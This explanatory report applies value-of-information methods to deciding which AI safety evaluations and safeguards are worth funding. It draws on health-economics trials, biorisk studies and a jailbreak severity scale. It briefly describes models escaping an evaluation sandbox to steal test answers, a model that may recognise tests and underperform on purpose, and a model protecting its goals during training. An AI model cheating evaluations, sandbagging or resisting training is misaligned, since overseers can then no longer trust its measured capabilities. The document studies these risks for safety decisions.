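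If only quick studies are available, the developer should study D rather than B, because D is close enough to its threshold for weak evidence to change the decision. E has a higher EVPI than A, but the harm is so rare that even an alarm from a 90% accurate study would raise its likelihood to only 0.9%, well below the 2% threshold. A study of E would need to be about 99% accurate to achieve most of its potential value. For A, an all-clear from a 90% accurate study would reduce the likelihood to exactly 10%, where fixing the jailbreak and leaving it alone cost the same.

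### The price of a study and of waiting for it

EVSI does not include what the study costs. The developer should run it only if this is positive:

net value = EVSI − cost of the study − cost of delay

If many people will face the same decision, the analyst first multiplies EVSI by the number of people. A test method that would inform decisions about ten future models could be worth far more than one that informs a single release.

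Waiting for research can cost more than the research itself. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* estimates the value of further research on a bladder test that some women have before surgery. The research would have an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of £30 million and would cost £1.8 million. The delay in putting a recommendation into practice would cost another £8.9 million, leaving a net value of about £19 million.

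Suppose the careful study of B costs $2 million and takes so long that a safeguard added afterwards would prevent only three quarters of the harm. The delay matters only when the harm is coming and the study correctly detects it, and the probability of that is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. In that case the developer still suffers $200 million of harm, so the expected cost of delay is $3.6 million. The net value is 11.5 − 2 − 3.6 = $5.9 million, so the study is still a good investment.

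A study of D with the same accuracy, cost and delay is worth much less, only about $0.4 million net. The expected cost of delay is 0.3 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about $2 million. If the study took another month, buying the safeguard at once could be better. The developer might also restrict the model temporarily while it investigates, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That would reduce the harm from waiting, but the lost use of the model would count as a cost.

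### Free information and Blackwell's ordering

A study that costs nothing and causes no delay cannot make an ideal decision maker worse off on average. The decision maker could ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so it will depart from that plan only if the result makes another action look better. The British statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967, which assumes that the decision maker minimises expected loss and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. A study can still mislead in a particular case. Of the 1,000 developers who run the careful study, 98 buy a safeguard they didn't need, but as a group the developers still do better than they would have without the study.

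Good's result compares a study with no study. Comparing two studies usually requires knowing the decision, but the mathematician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that some pairs can be ranked without knowing it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) sets out the theorem. One study is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the results of the second by adding random noise to the results of the first, a process statisticians call garbling. This is possible exactly when every decision maker who revises probabilities correctly would do at least as well with the first study, whatever their starting probabilities and losses.

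The careful study of B is better than the quick one in this sense. If the careful study's answers were reversed at random 37.5% of the time, it would be right 60% of the time, as often as the quick study. A laboratory, a regulator and a hospital should therefore all prefer the careful study if the two cost the same, even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

Most pairs of studies have no such order. Suppose one study of B has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 60%, and another has the reverse. With the $25 million safeguard, the sensitive study is worth $5.5 million and the specific one $9.1 million, because false alarms are expensive. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the developer would buy it unless a study gave good reason not to. The sensitive study would then be worth $2.8 million. The specific study would be worth nothing, because it misses 40% of real dangers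 and the developer would still buy the safeguard after a negative result. An evaluator who publishes a single accuracy figure leaves out the sensitivity and specificity needed to tell these studies apart.

### When information does harm

People do not always revise their probabilities correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system that has used some of the same evidence as they have. If the person treats the advice as independent, they count the shared evidence twice, and even informative advice can make their decisions worse.

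This could happen in safety testing. Suppose the developer receives two reports of the quick study of B and mistakes them for independent studies. After an alarm, it would put the likelihood at 4.4% and buy the safeguard, although the true figure is still 2.97%. Its expected loss would be 0.404 × 25 + 0.008 × 800 = $16.5 million, which is $0.5 million more than if it had never seen the study.

New information can also lead people to gather less of the better information they already had access to. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that when AI advice becomes more informative, even a rational person may check less for themselves before the advice is good enough to replace those checks. This saves effort but may make the final decision worse. An automated safety score could have this effect if reviewers relied on it and stopped reading transcripts.

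Strategic opponents are a problem even for an ideal decision maker. If a study shows that most attackers use one form of a jailbreak, they may switch to another once the developer blocks it. A calculation that treated their behaviour as fixed would overstate the study's value. The ability to learn more can also backfire. Hospitals might share records of AI errors with an evaluator only because it cannot tell which hospital made each error. If the evaluator gained a way to identify them, they might stop sharing, and it would know less than before.

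Publishing results also creates a risk if they help people misuse a model. Suppose publishing the careful study of B in full would raise the probability of an $800 million attack with some other, unprotected model by 1.5 percentage points. This would add $12 million in expected losses, more than the $11.5 million the study was worth. The developer should then still run the study but keep the dangerous details private. The proof that free information cannot hurt covers only what one decision maker learns, so it doesn't rule out harm from other people learning the same thing.

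### Penicillin allergies and cancer trials

Health economists have used these methods for decades to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* (Yang, Bestwick and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example. It examines whether England's National Health Service should offer allergy tests in advance to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. About 6% of patients in British general practice have such a record, often wrongly. Because of the record, doctors give them other antibiotics, which may work less well and are associated with increased resistance.

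The data came from 811 adults in a randomised trial that stopped recruiting early because of COVID-19. Projected over five years, testing would save £83 per patient and add 0.036 quality-adjusted life years (one is equal to a year in full health). If the health service values each of those years at £20,000, the average net benefit is £806 per patient. The average is positive because the possible gains were larger than the possible losses, even though the probability that testing is the better choice was only 48%. On these figures, the service should offer the tests, but it would also have good reason to keep studying them.

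Yang and colleagues calculated the value of a follow-on trial with 1,267 participants that would take 46 months and cost about £2.4 million. If the trial recorded only clinical outcomes, its expected value of sample information (EVSI) would be £249 per patient. About 80,000 patients would be eligible over the next ten years, so the trial would avoid about £19.6 million in losses from wrong decisions, for a net value of £17.2 million. If it also recorded costs and quality of life, its EVSI would rise to £3,097 per patient and its net value to £241.5 million, an increase far larger than the cost of the trial.

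These figures depend heavily on the model. The researchers had no data on quality of life beyond the first year, so they assumed it stayed constant for the next four. When they grouped patients by whether they had actually received a test, the probability that testing was worthwhile fell to about 20%. Calculating the value of a study therefore also requires judgements about uncertain inputs.

Getting committees to use such numbers is harder. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt with SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. Between February 2015 and December 2016, the researchers estimated the value of nine proposed trials. The members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate.

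The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. The committee changed its average score for eight of the nine proposals and ranked them differently, but it did not reverse any approval or rejection. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value, on cancers whose original site is unknown, had the worst score before the committee saw the estimate, and its score did not change. Of the members who answered a survey afterwards, 42% supported making the estimates a regular part of reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

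The negative values arose mainly because some of the drugs would cost more than their health benefits were worth. Under the rule about free information, an ideal decision maker would lose nothing, because they would refuse such a drug even after a successful trial. A negative value makes sense only if doctors would adopt the drug anyway. Some investigators thought it unfair that drug prices they could not control should count against their trials, so Carlson and colleagues also calculated the values without treatment costs, and all nine were positive.

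### Early uses for AI

In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) apply the value of information to choosing an AI system. They calculate how much a model's predictions could add to the information that people's decisions already reflect. In an online experiment, participants improved more with the model that could add more by this measure. An accurate model can therefore be of little use as an adviser if it mostly repeats what people know.

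*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, November 2026) uses the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) to decide which AI pilots a company should pay for. The framework treats EVPI only as an upper limit on what an experiment could be worth, and requires an EVSI for each specific experiment. In one invented example, a company could plant 59 unsafe actions to see whether its controls catch them. EVPI is $1,139,964, but the test is worth only $364,648, about a third as much.

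EVPI is the most that any study could be worth, so it can be enough to rule out a pilot. For an agent that issues refunds without human approval, EVPI is $88,629 and a live pilot would cost $200,000, so no result could justify the expense. The company's risk rules would not permit that pilot anyway, but they allow a $15,000 trial in which the agent makes decisions without carrying them out. This trial would reveal nothing about the money saved, so Srivastava gives it an EVSI of zero on that question and recommends it for what it could show about errors. Srivastava does not calculate what that knowledge is worth, so the case for the trial is incomplete.

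The pilot with the highest expected value of sample information (EVSI) does not get funding for its proposed purpose. It would test a tool that issues refunds after a person approves each one. The pilot would cost $140,000, and its EVSI is $335,104. But the company's rules forbid using the tool on the proposed scale, however well the pilot goes, because the remaining risk would be too high. The EVSI calculation left out this rule. With the rule included, the pilot cannot change the decision, so its value for that purpose is zero. Srivastava advises the company to redesign the project and then reconsider the pilot. All the examples are synthetic, so they test the framework's logic, not whether it would improve a real company's choices.

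Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about evaluating agents already in use. If a company cannot repair its agent, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, evaluation does not reduce its losses. The value of a finding also depends on how many repairs the company can make. In their example, an agent has two possible faults. Exactly one is real and would cause a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A company that can make two repairs would make both and gain 8. If it knew which fault was real, it would make one repair and gain 9, so the information is worth 1. A company that can make only one repair would have to guess, for an expected gain of 4, so the same information is worth 5 to it. A small safety team may therefore need good evaluations more than a large one.

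Zhang and Esposito also studied 2,611 recordings from an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The company received new evaluation results about every two weeks, but made only three relevant changes to the live agent in five months. This suggests that the company had a greater shortage of repairs than of information, although it might simply have preferred to release changes in batches.

The results also went out of date. The researchers estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it had after the largest update. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on only 14 rounds of evaluation. The agent's measured reliability also moved in a few sudden steps, so results do not go out of date at the steady rate that the calculation assumes. When the results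 are precise, their formula for the best interval between evaluations is

interval = √(2*c* / *κq*)

where *c* is the cost of an evaluation, *q* is how fast the agent's reliability drifts, and *κ* is how much the company loses by acting on an inaccurate estimate. An evaluation that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

Zhang and Esposito could not calculate what the evaluations had been worth, because the company had evaluated the agent throughout and there was no comparison group, so they calculated a break-even point instead. The evaluators' pay came to $7,806 a month, and by September the company was receiving about 428 fewer interview complaints a month than if those complaints had kept pace with technical ones. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the evaluations had to cause at least 18% of that reduction to pay for themselves. At $25 per complaint, they had to cause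 at least 73%.

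## Estimating the inputs when harms are unlike and evidence is weak

Unlike the developer in the invented case, who knew every likelihood, harm and safeguard cost exactly, a real developer has to estimate them. This can mean weighing deaths against lost money and guessing what a test score implies about what will happen outside the test, and one poor estimate can reorder the whole list.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

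The most direct method is to convert every harm into money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from cyberattacks in US dollars, which suits ransoms and lost business. Deaths must first be assigned a dollar value. Suppose the $800 million of harm from finding B, the ambiguous biology result, stands for 80 deaths at $10 million each. At a likelihood of 2%, the $25 million safeguard is not worth buying. If the developer valued each death at more than about $15.6 million, the harm would exceed $1.25 billion and the safeguard would be worth buying. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much. Some harms, such as the loss of public trust in elections, have no accepted price, so the analyst has to choose one.

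Multi-attribute weighting, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), scores each kind of harm on its own scale and then adds the weighted scores. Suppose the worst biology finding on a list could kill 80 people and the worst agent finding could cost $30 million. Each gets 100 points on its own scale. If a panel gives deaths a weight of 0.9 and money a weight of 0.1, the weighted scores are 90 and 10. The panel may not realize that its weights value 80 deaths at nine times $30 million, or about $3.4 million per death.

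Weights also depend on the other findings on the list. If someone adds a finding about a failure that could kill 800 people, the 80 deaths drop to 10 points on the scale for deaths. Unless the panel revises its weights, those 80 deaths then contribute 9 points to the total, and the $30 million loss ranks above them.

A developer can rank findings within each kind of harm without exchange rates by keeping separate lists. This works well if each list has its own team and budget, but dividing money between the teams still implies an exchange rate. A developer that refuses to spend $25 million on B, where the expected toll is 1.6 deaths, has implicitly decided that preventing a death is worth less than $15.6 million.

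In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) defend ordinal severity ratings. They argue that numerical scores are often arbitrary, and cite evidence that curators of an AI incident database gave the same incident different severity ratings. Their method takes incidents that people have already labelled by harm type and severity, and calculates how concentrated each type is across the severity levels. Vei and colleagues recommend dealing with political and physical harms first because these were the most concentrated. They report that the ranking is stable when they change the order of severity levels, add noise to the labels or vary the number of labels.

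A stable ranking can still be a poor guide to action, because concentration is different from the amount of harm, and a method built on past incidents has no data on disasters that have not happened. The strong correlation with an older ordinal index, which Vei and colleagues treat as confirmation of their measure, adds little because, as they acknowledge, the two are linear transformations of each other when applied to the same rankings.

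Ordinal severity has another drawback when likelihoods differ. It shows which of two findings has the larger expected loss only if the more harmful finding is also the likelier one. In the invented case, the orders by likelihood and by harm are exact opposites, so none of the ten pairs can be ranked this way. For findings that compete for the same budget, a stated exchange rate seems the best of these methods, because critics can see the rate and recalculate the ranking with their own.

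### From a test score to a probability of harm

A high score on a dangerous task shows that a model can do the task in a test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the chance of harm also depends on whether attackers would adopt the model and what they would achieve with it. For example, researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another group saw a sudden fall in attacks that year and attributed it to the closure of a free domain registration service. Writing emails was probably not what limited the scammers. Some may write clumsy emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test of fluent writing measures the wrong skill.

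One way to include the missing steps is to multiply conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the model has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, if it does) × P(harm follows, if they do)

Finding B's likelihood came from a shorter chain of this kind, a 10% chance of real uplift times a 20% chance of harmful misuse. A biology test provides evidence only about the first factor, and only under the conditions the evaluators tried. An attacker might give the model better tools, be more skilled than the test subjects, or try for longer.

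Good results are harder to trust when a model may have recognised the test and held back. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 50% chance its model gives real uplift. The test detects uplift 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A negative result then reduces the chance of uplift to 10% and B's likelihood to 2%, below the action threshold of 3.1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and hold back. The same negative result leaves a 29% chance of uplift and a likelihood of 5.8%, so the developer should buy the safeguard. With these figures, the decision changes once the chance of holding back exceeds about 7%. That chance can't be measured by counting how often a model seems aware of a test, because a model can recognise a test and still perform at full capability.

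Cheating inflates scores. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained solutions to the test. A score earned that way is a poor measure of the skills the test was meant to assess, although the break-in was itself evidence of considerable ability.

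Benchmarks also have more ordinary flaws. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks and lists 57 ways they could mislead someone making a real decision, along with 196 possible remedies. One flaw is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, and so tune a model until it does well. The paper's scoring system, BenchRisk, gives this flaw a severity of 0.8 out of 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark called AILuminate restricts repeated runs, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, an older benchmark, has no such restriction, so its risk is not reduced.

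All 26 benchmarks scored with BenchRisk had significant problems in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the results stay useful. But BenchRisk multiplies subjective ratings, much as a risk matrix does, and when five reviewers scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. An evaluator could take the flaws that apply to a biology test and ask whether each makes the score too high or too low, which a BenchRisk total does not show.

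### What a null result in 2025 says about later models

A trial with people removes some of this guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work, without instruction, on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

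Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Those with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

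So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a developer started with the 10% chance of uplift in finding B, and the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm. The null result would reduce the chance of uplift only to 7% if dangerous uplift means doubling the odds, but to 3% if it means tripling them. B's likelihood would drop from 2% to 1.4% or 0.6%, respectively.

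These revisions apply to the models in the trial, mainly the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Later users may not face some of the obstacles that participants did. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The result is also not direct evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

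Other evidence is less reassuring, but it concerns different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the trial alongside a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and practised observation, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial's most lasting result may be the 6.6% success rate without AI, because future trials can use it as a baseline for newer models.

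The trial also provides a rare cost figure. A researcher who helped run it, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million and the preparation at more than a year's work for four people. With a 5% false-alarm rate and the other figures for B, a trial with a 36% chance of detecting dangerous uplift would have an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of about $3.7 million. A 73% chance would raise this to $8.7 million. Either would justify the cost, but the delay is a bigger obstacle. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests used at each release. This makes sense only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards after release.

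The cost of a safeguard is harder to estimate. METR suspects that the filters AI companies use against biological misuse took teams of engineers months to build. The filters also block some legitimate scientists, so a figure such as B's $25 million would have to include the value of the research they hinder.

### Asking experts for numbers

Where there are no trials or records, evaluators usually ask experts. One structured method, the IDEA protocol, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then compare reasons in a discussion meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to produce agreement. Afterwards, each gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

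Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used this method to translate benchmark results into a probability. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest benchmark task the model could solve. They used five tasks from a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 and 330 minutes to solve each of the five. Professional forecasters had already estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

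The experts put the probability at 30–35% with the models of 2024, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, the second estimate would multiply the expected loss by 1.6 to 2.6. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misread what was asked. For the 42-minute task, final answers ranged from 27% to 45%. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

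Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought real malware development involves many interconnected problems, so solving isolated puzzles would make little difference. A trial in which people tried to complete a realistic attack with and without AI might settle this, but testing models on more puzzles would not.

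The same research group later tried the approach on nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine experts estimated the inputs for one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the AI-related estimates for the other eight. On the ransomware case, the models' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk predicted by the humans could be more than ten times that predicted by the models. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, but publish them so that other experts can find where they disagree.

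Biology experts have erred in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

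Experts, however, overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the novice trial. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, expected 40%. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as an earlier panel's, although the condition that the earlier panel expected to raise it to 1.5% had already been met. The two panels differed, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts.

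The middle half of those outbreak estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After seeing the trial result and each other's forecasts, the forecasters agreed more closely, and the median fell to 0.2%. Closer agreement is useful only if their estimates moved towards the truth, which nobody can yet check.

### Does calculation only add false precision?

A critic can fairly say that this method gives vague judgments a misleading precision. The rank of finding E, the sign that the model protects its goals during training, depends heavily on a guessed likelihood. Raising that likelihood from 0.1% to 1% raises E's expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from $1.96 million to $19.6 million and moves it from third place to first, ahead of B at $15.5 million. The outbreak forecasters' estimates differed by much more than a factor of ten.

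| Likelihood of E | EVPI ($ million) | Place in the EVPI ranking | EVSI of a 90% accurate study ($ million) | Buy the safeguard without a study? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | Fourth | 0 | No |
| 0.1% | 1.96 | Third | 0 | No |
| 1% | 19.6 | First | 13.7 | No |
| 5% | 38 | First | 24.4 | Yes |

The developer should therefore state where the 0.1% came from whenever it reports "$1.96 million" for E. The table is also useful without a precise likelihood. E has the highest EVPI of the five if its likelihood is between about 0.8% and 61%, and its safeguard is worth buying if the likelihood is above 2%. These break-even probabilities help because experts who cannot choose between 0.1% and 0.3% may still be able to say whether anything above 0.8% would surprise them.

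Ranges help in a similar way. Suppose every likelihood in the invented case could be half or twice the stated figure, up to 100%. The developer should still fix A and C and decline to buy the safeguard for E. Only the decisions on B and D could change, so the likelihoods for B and D are the ones worth debating.

Research to narrow a wide range is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the experts are split between 0.1% and 1% for E, finding out which is right would not change the decision about the safeguard, because both are below 2%. If they are evenly split between 0.1% and 5%, the answer would be worth up to $19 million. The developer would otherwise buy the $40 million safeguard, and the answer would give it an even chance of learning that it could accept an expected loss of $2 million instead.

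Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray, Barrett and colleagues observe that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times as much can be shown to be wrong. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but weaker for E. If E's likelihood is 0.1%, the developer would learn almost nothing from a decade without disaster about whether the estimate was right.

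Deep disagreement about starting probabilities is harder to deal with. Suppose five experts put E's likelihood at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The median and the mean are both standard ways to combine opinions, but E ranks third on the list for study with the median (0.1%) and first with the mean (about 1.2%).

Robust decision rules are meant to avoid combining opinions. One common rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra expected loss compared with the best action for the true likelihood. If E's likelihood could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, doing nothing could cost up to $60 million more than buying the safeguard, and buying it could cost up to $38 million more than doing nothing, so the rule favours buying. If the top of the range were 3%, the first figure would be only $20 million and the rule would favour doing nothing. The choice now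 depends on the edge of the range instead of the best guess, and experts usually have even less evidence about the edge.

Value of information is an average over the possibilities in the model, so a harm that nobody has listed adds nothing to it, however wide the ranges on the other harms. A team planning a cyber evaluation a few years ago might have listed the misuse of its results but left out the chance that the model would break into another company to get the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can model every scenario, and they do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. A laboratory can set aside time and money for open-ended testing, but it will have to choose the amount without an estimate of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

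### Whether a matrix avoids the problem

Users of a risk matrix only have to choose a likelihood band, but this is still a judgement about likelihood, and its effect on the ranking is harder to see. In the matrix used earlier for the five findings, E scores 5 at any likelihood below 1%, so most of the disagreement about E does not affect its score. At 1%, E moves up a band and scores 10, level with the small factual errors (C) and behind only the cyber jailbreak (A).

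The bands often describe what people know accurately, and it is a mistake to replace them with a single score. A developer who can say only that E's likelihood is below 1% could calculate the EVPI at both ends of that band and get a range from zero to almost $19.6 million. B's EVPI of $15.5 million falls inside that range, so the developer does not yet know which finding to study first. Asking the experts whether E's likelihood could plausibly be above 0.8% would take little effort, but a developer who saw only a score of 5 would not know that the question matters.

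## Rating jailbreaks and flaws in AI agents

In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic responded by drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, was already developing a scoring system for flaws in AI systems, including agents. Both schemes rate findings one at a time and are partly based on the scores used for software flaws.

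### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the government put export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the government's action as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

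CNAS quotes Anthropic describing the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence", and the administration describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was mainly talking about how much the jailbreak unlocked, and the administration about how far to trust the report. Both could be right, because a credible partner can report a minor flaw.

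Anthropic later reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. *Feds freaked over Fable 5* reports that one outsider, the security expert Katie Moussouris, thought the model was doing ordinary defensive work and had not been jailbroken.

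The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the classifier prevented little harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It was probably still worth building because it addressed the concern that had taken the model off the market.

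The most useful study in June was a simple test of the same requests on weaker models. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a jailbreak gives attackers something new, in which case it will cause $100 million of harm during the 20 days needed to fix it. Suspending the model prevents the harm but costs $1 million a day. Leaving the model online has an expected cost of $30 million, while suspending it for all 20 days costs $20 million. The official could instead suspend it for two days while testers try the requests on weaker models, and continue the suspension only if those models fail. If the comparison is reliable, the expected cost is $2 million + 0.3 × $18 million = $7.4 million.

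The comparison would be more convincing if someone other than the developer made it. CNAS wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to set up a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from across the industry.

### Four axes and five bands

Developers will need to rank jailbreaks because they cannot eliminate them. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they do.

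Before drafting the scale, Anthropic had sorted jailbreaks into three rough types. A minor jailbreak gets past Anthropic's classifiers only for probably harmless requests that they deliberately block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor.

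The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, replaces these types with scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a cybersecurity expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
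- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

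Anthropic explains that the first axis, capability gain, depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about cyberattacks, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much the attacker must know about language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and rates the finding CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless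 example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Based on Anthropic's test results, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would probably also be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, and its defence had rested on capability gain, the only axis that can settle the rating by itself. That is a reason for outsiders to score this axis. Letting it settle the rating still makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm, however easy it is to use.

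### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's examples, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. In the third, someone does the same today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic treats the first two as more severe and gives the third a capability gain of zero, so it is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but attackers now have other tools that can find the flaw.

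For a single developer, this moving baseline is a strength of the scale, because a safeguard can prevent only the harm that attackers would not cause without the model. Finding A, the invented cyber jailbreak, could cause $20 million of harm, and its safeguard costs $2 million. If attackers could cause $18 million of that harm with other tools, the safeguard would prevent only $2 million. Its action threshold would rise from 10% to 100%, so it would not be worth buying.

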